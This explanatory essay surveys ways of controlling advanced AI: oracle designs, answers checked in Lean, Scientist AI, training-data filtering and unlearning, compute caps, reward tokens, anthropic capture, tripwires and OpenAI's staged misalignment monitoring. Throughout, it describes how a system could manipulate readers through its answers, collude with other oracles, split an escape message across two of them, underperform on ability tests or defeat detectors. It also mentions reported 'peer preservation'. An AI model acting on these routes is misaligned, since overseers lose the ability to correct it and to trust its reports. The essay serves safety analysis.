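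The biggest weakness of the counterfactual oracle design is that it assumes the oracle cares only about its reward. An oracle that cared about events after its shutdown, perhaps because it wanted a successor to go free, could leave a manipulative message for people to read afterward. The design therefore fails the worst-goals test, which the fixed list passes. People could combine the two methods by making a counterfactual oracle choose its answer from a fixed list.

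### Asking several oracles

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information. A simple program compares their answers and shows people only the ones that all the oracles agree on. He expects this to reduce the risk of manipulation only slightly.

Suppose three oracles answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and people accept an answer only when all three agree. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. People get no answer to 27% of their questions, but only about one in 730 of the answers they get is wrong. If half of each oracle's errors instead come from a textbook that misled all three, they are wrong together at least 5% of the time, and a fourth oracle that learned from the same textbook would not catch those shared errors. Systems that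 learn from similar web text by similar methods probably share many errors of this kind.

Shared aims are more dangerous, because the oracles would then agree on purpose, even without exchanging messages. If each prefers the same false answer and can work out that the others do too, each can give it. Oracles with unrelated goals may have no false answer that they all prefer, which makes the truth the easiest answer to agree on. But they can still share an intermediate goal. Three such systems may all seek more computing power, for example, and all answer yes when asked whether the laboratory should buy some. *AI Safety* (2026) also describes "peer preservation", in which present systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems.

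Splitting one answer between several oracles increases the risk. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust no message longer than 5 bits but want one of 1,024 possible answers. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. All 32 messages available to each oracle are safe, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If people cannot score the first half until they have the second, the oracles can each supply half of an escape message and both be rewarded for it. People can prevent this by verifying the first half and rewarding the first oracle before starting the second.

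Comparison also works much better for short answers than for long ones. Two honest oracles that each write an essay will not agree word for word, so whoever checks whether the essays mean the same thing has to read both.

### Answers that people can check

It would be better to ask for answers that people can check without trusting the system. If someone asks an oracle for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, it may reply with 83 and 97. Anyone can check this answer by multiplying the numbers, even if the oracle is malicious.

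Mathematical proofs can work in the same way with a proof checker, such as the one for Lean, a programming language for writing formal statements and proofs. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI had used 10,000 AI agents to settle a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that Lean had verified the proof. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much broader release of results from an internal model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, the release contained 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

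The checker can also have faults. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof, and a system rewarded for accepted proofs has an incentive to find any others. Xena recommends extra tests for AI-written code and noted in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. Engineers know how to work on this problem, for instance by writing a second, independent checker.

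Even a faultless checker shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement in the file. A person still has to decide whether that is the statement they meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They write that for every number *N* there are primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *N*, whose difference is at most 2. This is too weak, because *p* and *q* may be the same prime. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but the proof would show only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid had already proved.

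Something similar but much less crude happened with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five experts reviewed it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions with the standard ones by November 3, and announced on November 25 that they had finished checking. This part of the work consisted of deciding what the words should mean, which no computer could have done for them.

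Readers can also misjudge how much a checked proof covers. In December OpenAI released a Lean proof of a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that no space has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to refute the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean checked one. The six papers accompanying the proof conclude that there are infinitely many, which the Lean check does not cover.

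These gaps between statement and meaning look like honest mistakes or ordinary differences in scope. A hostile oracle could create one deliberately, so anyone who distrusts an oracle should write the formal statement themselves before it starts work.

Lean also doesn't control what people do with a theorem. A true theorem may be dangerous, for example if it leads to a fast way of breaking the codes that protect banks. Mathematicians also seldom want to know only that a theorem is true. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that one of OpenAI's papers introduces its central idea deep in the text, as if it were obvious, and that the Lean proof gives him no understanding. So people read the papers. If they did the same with a superintelligence, the channel would expand from one bit, valid or invalid, back to hundreds of pages of prose.

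### Scientist AI

Few questions outside mathematics have answers that a proof checker can test, so people usually have to rely on forecasts. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building Scientist AI, a predictor that has no goals of its own. Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, now directs research at LawZero, a nonprofit.

The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit. An inference machine then gives the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true, averaged over the theories. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and a chemical plant has a 20% chance of leaking under one and no chance under the other. The system should report 10%, whereas an ordinary network might rely on one theory and report zero.

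Bengio and colleagues try to keep the system from having goals mainly through its training. It learns from a fixed collection of data and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. If the data includes the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system learns that somebody wrote this and treats the truth of the claim as a separate question. It also starts afresh with every query, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. As with the counterfactual oracle, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would need a longer description, and each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial probability, so ten extra bits would divide it by 1,024.

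*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument more formal. It defines a predictor as dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, would make some serious harm too likely. Under stated conditions, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

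The hard part is estimating the two numbers to be multiplied, *R* and *C*. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and *C* to be modest because training never rewards consequences. The estimate of *C* seems more doubtful. Neural networks acquire many abilities that nobody rewarded directly, so the absence of a reward for steering the world is encouraging but not conclusive. The paper also lists requirements for converting raw text into suitable data but gives no algorithm for doing so. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments that could test them.

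Scientist AI is closer to motivation selection than to capability control, because its safety rests mainly on the absence of goals. But its basic output is narrow. A probability rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information. The explanations it can attach carry far more.

Even if the predictor has no goals, a user could build an agent from it. A short program could repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to make a certain company the richest in the world, carry out that action and include the result in the next query. Together, the program and the unaltered predictor would form an agent with a goal and a memory. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility and acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking systems, such as plans that involve gaining power as a step towards another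 goal.

Their main technical answer is to also use the predictor as a guard. Before the program acts, a second copy estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the program stops if this exceeds a threshold. That could work well for a careful company, because a predictor good enough to plan a theft is probably good enough to recognise one. It doesn't prevent an owner from removing the guard, and *From AGI to ASI* expects continued economic pressure to build systems that act without human involvement. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues rely on security measures, laws and treaties. The 2026 argument explicitly leaves out both misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor.

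*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the approach would run into the same alignment failures as agents. This seems too strong while the guard is in place, since people who supervise agents today lack an honest forecast of harm. But the predictor gives equally honest forecasts to anyone who holds it, and a thief could copy it without the guard.

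## Keeping a system ignorant or weak

Stunting, Bostrom's term for limiting a system's computing power, knowledge or skills, aims to make the system safe wherever it runs by leaving out the dangerous ability. For example, someone who steals a copy of a predictor does not get knowledge that the predictor never had.

Less computing power makes a system worse at almost everything, including its useful work. Withholding knowledge is more selective, since a system could be an excellent engineer without having read about viruses. Removing a skill selectively is often harder, because a system that can find a flaw in a program to fix it can also find one to exploit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether developers can filter out dangerous abilities that are so closely tied to useful ones.

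Stunting passes the worst-goals test only while the system stays ignorant or weak. A system with terrible goals can't use a fact it lacks, but it has a strong reason to learn it. Bostrom's dilemma also applies, since a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful. Bostrom also warned that withholding information is an unreliable check on a superintelligence, which might infer a great deal from very little evidence or from reasoning alone.

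### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a language model ignorant of a subject is to filter its training data. Developers scan the text with a program that needs little compute, discard whatever it flags, and train the model from scratch on the rest.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. More than 90% of documents passed this step.

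In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept the harmless ones, so about 5% of that phase's documents were discarded. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

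The usual test of the resulting ignorance offers four answers to each question, and always picking the longest scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading, but caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

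They then tried to teach the model the missing subject. The model stayed ignorant through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

This is impressive compared with earlier methods but small in absolute terms. The original training used about 1,800 times as much text, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to train for 100 steps could probably train for many more. They think the scarcity of good training material may be a bigger obstacle, since the harmless stand-in and its test questions alone cost over $200,000 to produce.

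The filtered models could still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of a chosen topic, prevented this, but no defence they tried survived further training combined with a helpful prompt. Filtering therefore leaves the ability to understand the subject largely intact, so a filtered system stays ignorant only if people also keep it away from libraries, search engines and users who paste in papers.

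The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering works better on whole domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and Casper and colleagues add that it has failed on some niche scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost any text.

### Hiding single words

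Discarding whole documents wastes harmless text. If an article about growing lettuce without soil mentions *E. coli* once, a document-level filter must either keep the mention or discard the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid only the unwanted tokens, replacing each with a blank that the model was not trained to predict. They chose medicine as the knowledge to filter out because models small enough for the experiment could learn a measurable amount of it.

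In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion adjustable numbers, hiding tokens worked far better than discarding documents. The model with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and kept their general knowledge, but lost a little knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

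The effect grew with model size across the range Rathi and Radford tested, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. They cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. They also relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. Developers of a superintelligence would have no system more capable than it to label the data, so they would have to trust a weaker one to recognise every passage from which the superintelligence could learn something dangerous.

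### Unlearning

A developer who discovers after training that a model has learned from unwanted material may not want to pay to train it again. Machine unlearning tries to change the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen that material. One simple method adjusts the model's weights to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, while ordinary training on other text preserves its other abilities.

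A model that stops giving an answer may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a precise definition of real removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the information is truly gone, the model's numbers should give no clue to which year is right. Formally,

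*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* is the trained model, *U*(*θ*) is the model after unlearning, and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger tested this with facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths, and asked it about the remaining fifth. Any improvement on that fifth had to come from knowledge the model had retained, since the retraining facts gave no clues to the others. The model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy with every unlearning method they tested, provided that unlearning had left its other abilities largely intact.

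Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most of the 12 unlearning methods it tested in image classifiers only suppressed the information, which remained in the models' inner layers. In a controlled test in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret edited out of a model returned after one to three steps of training on it, about as quickly as an unedited model became confident of it. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result that outside testers have confirmed for such methods is resistance to several hundred steps of training.

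Unlearned knowledge can even return by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of the authors. Training it to answer questions about other authors' full names brought back the forgotten names. Training on different questions about the ten forgotten authors restored the names much less effectively, so similar wording mattered more than a shared subject. Rephrasing the material in many ways before unlearning it made the names less likely to return. A system that keeps learning as it works might therefore recover a forgotten fact from harmless tasks.

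In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reported a promising combination. They filtered medical documents out of the training text and then, after every fifty steps of ordinary training, took one step in reverse on some of the discarded documents. The model thus never got far in learning the subject. They measured how much medical text it took to bring each model, with about a billion adjustable numbers, up to an unfiltered model's level at predicting medical articles:

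| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression throughout training | 2,090,000 |

Suppression's advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest models to twentyfold in the largest, with little damage outside medicine and biology. The amounts in the table, though, range from the equivalent of about one short book to about 15 long ones.

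These numbers are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a question about a particular virus usually requires knowing the relevant fact. A figure for how long ignorance lasts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

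### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute limits a system's general capability without requiring anyone to decide what it may know. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Governments can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run, but nobody can directly measure a system's intelligence before the system exists.

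The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring from 10²² FLOP. The ban would start at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the ban threshold.

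The treaty would also ban further training above 10²³ FLOP on existing models. Many of these are free to download, so no government could stop people from using them, but the drafters think governments could stop people from improving them greatly.

Experts disagree about where to set a cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four give no number, and the strict limits in the other four range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the first stage of training or to include later improvement and the computing power a finished model uses. A limit on training alone does not stop an owner from running a million copies of a model, or from running one copy on a single problem for a month.

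A fixed cap also weakens as researchers find better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same number of operations. Suppose a cap allows *C* operations and efficiency doubles every *d* years. After *t* years, developers can achieve what would once have taken

*C* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

operations. If efficiency doubles every year, the cap allows eight times the original effective compute after three years. The draft treaty's ban would then permit a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 after about 19 months. After ten years, the effective limit would have risen about a thousandfold, which is the whole distance between the strictest and loosest proposals. Yearly doubling is only an illustration, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect.

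Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), members of a treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Lowering the cap would work for a while, but if efficiency doubled every year and governments halved the cap to match, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 10²¹ within a decade. The 16 chips could do that much training in about 17 hours, so inspectors would have to watch very many small computers.

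The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, which cause the erosion. This restriction seems much harder to enforce than a compute cap, since a new algorithm may need only a few people and a whiteboard. A compute cap is most useful for gaining time, and how much time it gains depends on how well governments can slow that research.

### Limiting access and knowledge instead of intelligence

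Some critics think that restricting intelligence is the wrong priority anyway. In November 2026, Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argued that developers and governments should instead restrict what a system can reach and what it knows. Luuk scores intelligence (*I*), knowledge (*K*) and access (*C*) from 0 to 1 and describes a system's impact on the world as

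*IKC* + *KC* + *C*.

Intelligence has an effect only when the system also has knowledge and access, and even a stupid system can do great harm if it has plenty of access. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, and it should be treated only as that, because it assumes the conclusion that access matters most.

Luuk also ran a simulation. An agent tests hypotheses to gain abilities, and some hypotheses become available only after it has confirmed others. Its intelligence is a number *β*. With probability *β* it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share *r* of the available hypotheses is useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

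*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

If one hypothesis in 20 is useful, a "superintelligent" agent with *β* = 0.9 picks a useful one 90.5% of the time, about six times as often as a "regular" agent with *β* = 0.1, which does so 14.5% of the time. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches but never exceeds nine (0.9/0.1).

The simulation covers six scenarios and five levels of intelligence, with 100 runs of each combination. The scenarios differ in how much the agent knows at the start, how many useless hypotheses are mixed in with the useful ones, and how long each test takes. Two also add ten checkpoints where the agent has to wait for authorisation. The table gives the average time the agents needed to gain every ability they could discover.

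| Scenario | Knowledge at the start | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few useless hypotheses | 70% | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| More useless hypotheses | 70% | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital | 10% | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital with checkpoints | 10% | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 10% | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical with checkpoints | 10% | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

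Luuk draws two main lessons from these results. The first is that slow experiments limit even a perfect chooser, which needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one. The second is that checkpoints slow the more intelligent agent most. In the digital scenario, they made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long but the regular agent only 1.6 times as long, because the regular agent was already wasting most of its time on useless tests.

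The case for checkpoints is plausible, and a bank that requires a second signature for large transfers already relies on the same idea. But the simulation gives no reason to prefer them to limits on intelligence. In the physical scenario, replacing the superintelligent agent with the regular one increased the time from 979 to 8,753, while adding checkpoints increased it only to 1,846. Luuk accepts that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario, but defends the paper's priorities by arguing that if a system is improving itself quickly, nobody will be able to reduce its intelligence in time, and if it is improving slowly, the other restrictions will have time to work. Luuk's other reason is that developers are unlikely to accept a limit that makes their product worse at everything.

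The evidence about knowledge is weaker still. The superintelligent agent finished slightly sooner when it started with 10% of the knowledge than when it started with 70%. But the scenarios also differ in other ways, and an agent finishes when it has discovered everything it can, which may not be the same set of abilities each time, so the table cannot show whether ignorance helps. Luuk mentions a fairer comparison in which agents that started with less knowledge did take longer, but doesn't show the data, and those agents ended with different levels of ability.

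The simulation's results also depend on its assumption that intelligence means choosing well from a list of tests that each take a fixed time. A superintelligence might design one experiment that answers 50 questions, or build an instrument that makes every later test faster. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out faster instruments, races between developers and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. The last omission matters because Bostrom expected a superintelligence to get around its ignorance by reasoning alone.

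### One branch of chemistry

Suppose a company builds a system that reasons better than any chemist, and wants it to design batteries, plastics and medicines but know nothing about explosives. Whether the company could keep it ignorant has to be judged partly by argument, because the closest experiments concern biology and medicine and used far less capable models.

The company first has to decide how much to filter. It can remove every document about explosives, but whether a compound explodes depends on how much energy it releases and how fast, and a battery designer needs to understand both, for example to prevent fires. Removing those principles as well would make the system unfit for its intended work. Bostrom's dilemma therefore applies even within a single subject, and it is made worse by the evidence that filtering works better on whole domains than on niche topics, because the company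 needs to filter narrowly.

If the general principles stay, the system may be able to work out the rest from them. Luuk is right that there are firm limits to this. Archimedes was as brilliant as any later scientist, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and measurement. The company's system, however, has nearly all of modern chemistry and lacks one piece. Its position is closer to that of Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 used the gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of several undiscovered elements. Chemists later found gallium and germanium to be much as he had described. A gap in the training text might even help the system, because it could tell from the neighbouring subjects what was missing.

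Casper and colleagues report that language models have shown a surprising ability to infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of training data, but it is still unclear whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data in practice.

Luuk's better argument is that a prediction isn't knowledge until somebody tests it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. In the same way, the system might have a good theory of explosives without being sure which compounds would work, how stable they would be or how to make them safely. Some of these details are as hard to guess as the founding year of the World Health Organization, because several answers would fit everything else the system knows. Filtering can probably keep such details from the system as long as nobody lets it read about them or run experiments.

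But a system can be dangerous without being certain. Suppose there are a million candidate compounds and each takes a week to test. Testing them all one at a time would take about 19,000 years. If the system can narrow the list to 20, an accomplice with a laboratory could finish in five months. The filter would have kept the system strictly ignorant of which compound works, but it would have gained the company only those five months.

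Filtering could therefore probably keep the system ignorant of particular facts about explosives chemistry, but not reliably of the whole subject. Filtering offers much more protection when the system is weaker and can't reconstruct what it never read, especially against users who lack the knowledge themselves. A company with a superintelligent chemist would also have to keep it away from laboratories and restrict the advice it gives. The company would still have to test whether the system is really ignorant, which is difficult because a system that had worked out the missing chemistry might have good reason not to mention it.

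## Incentives, tripwires and shutdown

Boxes, narrow answer formats and filtered training data all restrict a system, while Bostrom's other two methods, incentives and tripwires, leave its abilities intact. Incentives make cooperation more rewarding than defiance, and tripwires stop the system once it does something alarming. Both work only while people can still withhold the reward or cut the power, and a capable system may have good reason to prevent that.

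### Paying a system to cooperate

Suppose developers promise a system a reward for cooperating. Let *k* be the chance that they keep the promise, *R* the value the system puts on the reward, *q* the chance that defiance would succeed and *P* the value of what it would win. If failed defiance brings nothing, the system cooperates only when

*kR* > *qP*.

Suppose the promise's reliability *k* is 0.9, the reward *R* is 10 and the value of successful defiance *P* is 100. Cooperation is then worth 9, so the system does better by defying once its chance of success exceeds 9%. This is Carlsmith's condition for going rogue, with the value of failure set to zero. A perfectly reliable promise would raise the threshold only to 10%, and doubling the reward would raise it to 18%. Neither change helps much if the system's chance of success rises from 2% to 50% as it becomes more capable, so incentives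 suit fairly weak systems better than a superintelligence.

Bostrom proposes shrinking the prize instead. Danaher's IEET commentary explains that Bostrom imagines a system whose final goal is to receive "cryptographic reward tokens", secret numbers that people generate beforehand, lock away and destroy if the system tries to take them. The first token provides 99% of all the satisfaction the system could ever have, the next provides 99% of what remains, and so on. After one token, taking over the world could therefore add very little. In the example above, the prize would fall from ten times the reward to about 1.01 times, and defiance would be worthwhile only if it succeeded more than 89% of the time.

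Bostrom's own figures leave a smaller margin. He supposes that the risk of losing the next token is below 1% if the AI cooperates and at least 2% if it defies its controllers. If utility is capped at 1 and losing a token ends the payments, cooperating gives the AI a better than 0.99 chance of a token worth 0.99. That is worth more than 0.9801, even without counting later tokens. Defiance is worth at most 0.98, so cooperation is better, but perhaps by only about 0.0001.

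Bostrom himself has doubts about the scheme. The system depends on people to hand out the tokens, and they might become incapacitated, make a mistake or lose power to someone who would withhold the tokens. The system could try to reduce that risk by taking precautions that endanger everyone else. The people who hand out tokens also have to judge whether the system's work benefits them, and may reward work that only looks good.

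Somebody also has to give the system this goal, and a developer who could do that precisely might prefer a better one, though a secret number is much easier to define than human welfare.

Another of Bostrom's incentive schemes places the system among other AI systems with which it has to cooperate. This lowers *q*, because the others can resist a system that turns on them. The scheme might work well among systems of roughly equal ability, but it would fail if one became far more capable than the rest or if they all preferred to act together against people.

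### Anthropic capture

A system's beliefs about its own reality could also change its incentives. Bostrom calls one version of this "anthropic capture". Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about which observer one is likely to be, among all those who have the same evidence. A system that reasons this way might suspect that its world is a simulation and that whoever runs it rewards good conduct. Bostrom suggested that a line in the sand might then restrain it better than a steel door. The argument goes roughly as follows:

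1. A civilisation with enough computing power could simulate an AI system in a situation that the system cannot tell from the real one.
2. Such civilisations run many of these simulations, so simulated systems with the same evidence outnumber real ones.
3. A system with that evidence should therefore think that it is probably simulated.
4. The simulators reward systems that cooperate with their apparent makers, and stop the others.
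5. The system values this reward enough to give up what it could win by defying people in the real world.

One objection to the claim about feasibility is that simulating a convincing world for a superintelligence might take an enormous amount of computing, and the system might run experiments that expose flaws in the simulation. Simulating the situation of a newly built system inside a box would take much less computing, though, because such a system sees very little of its world.

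Nobody has evidence that anyone runs these simulations. If there were 999 simulated systems for every real one, a system that considered itself equally likely to be any of them would put the chance that it is simulated at 99.9%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to assign the probability, and a superintelligence might use another rule.

The simulators' preferences are even harder to guess. They might reward obedience, but they might equally reward boldness, or only want to see what happens. Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same problem, because a different god might punish that belief. If the system thinks simulators are as likely to reward defiance as cooperation, and by the same amount, the two possibilities cancel out.

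Whether anthropic capture works may depend most on the system's goals. A system that wants to fill the real world with factories places no value on simulated ones, so it may reason that its choice matters only if its world is real, and act as if it is. Anthropic capture is more likely to work on a system that wants something a simulator can easily provide, such as a high score.

Even for that kind of system, the argument works only if the chance of being in a simulation, or the reward for cooperating there, is fairly large. Suppose that in the real world defiance has a 50% chance of winning a prize of 100, and cooperation is worth 9. A system that was sure its world was real would defy people. If simulators would reward cooperation with 100 and defiance with nothing, the system cooperates once it thinks the chance that it is in their simulation exceeds 29%. If the reward for cooperation were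 only 10, that chance would have to exceed 80%.

It would be unwise to rely on any of this, because people cannot easily check whether a system finds the argument convincing, and the system might change its mind after a little more thought. The same suspicion could also weaken ordinary incentives, since a system that doubts its makers are real has less reason to count on their promises. Danaher notes that Bostrom lists the simulation hypothesis among the reasons reward tokens might fail.

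### What a tripwire can watch

A tripwire may stop the system automatically or oblige people to stop it. Either way, it does not require the system to want anything in particular, so it passes the worst-goals test as long as the system can neither avoid the detector nor disable it. Danaher lists three things that Bostrom would have tripwires watch:

- **Abilities.** Developers test the system regularly and stop the project if it shows a new skill, improves unusually fast or comes close to a threshold they have set.
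- **Behaviour.** Detectors around a box look for attempts to get out, such as a radio signal from a machine that should not be sending any.
- **Internal activity.** Developers monitor the system's processing for suspicious changes, for example in how it represents its final goals.

A behavioural tripwire usually responds to an attempt that has already begun, so it has to work before the attempt succeeds. Ability tests can give earlier warning, but a system might deliberately underperform on them. Internal activity could reveal a plan before the system acts on it, if people knew what a dangerous plan looked like in a neural network.

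Tests also miss failures that appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

Bostrom doubts that tripwires would work against a superintelligence, and he also worries that their designers may lose patience if alarms keep interrupting their work. They might switch the alarms off, but restarting the system too readily can be just as bad. A developer who changes the system slightly after each alarm and tries again will eventually produce one that sets off no alarm, which may be safe or may only be better at avoiding detection.

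### Why most alarms are false

Alarms try developers' patience partly because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, the detector catches 99% of dangerous runs, and it gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098,

or about one in a hundred. In a million runs, the detector catches 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. Someone who investigates these alarms may go through dozens without finding anything, and is likely to look less carefully at the next one.

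Stopping every flagged run is still the better policy if letting a dangerous run continue would do more than about a hundred times as much harm as interrupting a harmless one. A developer who fears a catastrophe should readily agree that the difference is that large, at least when an interruption wastes an hour of computing.

A second detector helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same accuracy and checks only the flagged runs, it passes on 98 dangerous runs and about 100 harmless ones, so about half the remaining alarms are real. A third such detector leaves 97 dangerous runs and one harmless one. Each stage misses about one in a hundred of the dangerous runs it checks, a small loss for removing nearly all the false alarms. These figures don't hold if the detectors share a weakness, such as a tendency to clear any run in which the model's written reasoning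 gives a plausible excuse.

It also treats the 99% detection rate as fixed, although developers can measure it only on dangerous behaviour they already know about. Suppose a system that understands the first detector cuts that detector's rate to 10%. In a million runs, the detector now catches 10 dangerous ones instead of 99, but total alarms fall only from 10,098 to 10,009. Someone watching the number of alarms would probably not notice.

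### Alerts and halts at OpenAI

OpenAI's practice in 2026 resembles this staged design. In August, after the incidents that led to its first pause, OpenAI said that small detectors inspected a model's internal activity at every token it produced. The detectors pass suspicious cases to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and expensive than the last, which examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described four automated layers, from these detectors to an automated investigation, after which people respond.

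The August statement required such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, uses tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The company had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Making stopping the default is useful when real violations are rare, because tired staff who had just seen 50 false alarms could otherwise reasonably assume that the next one was false too.

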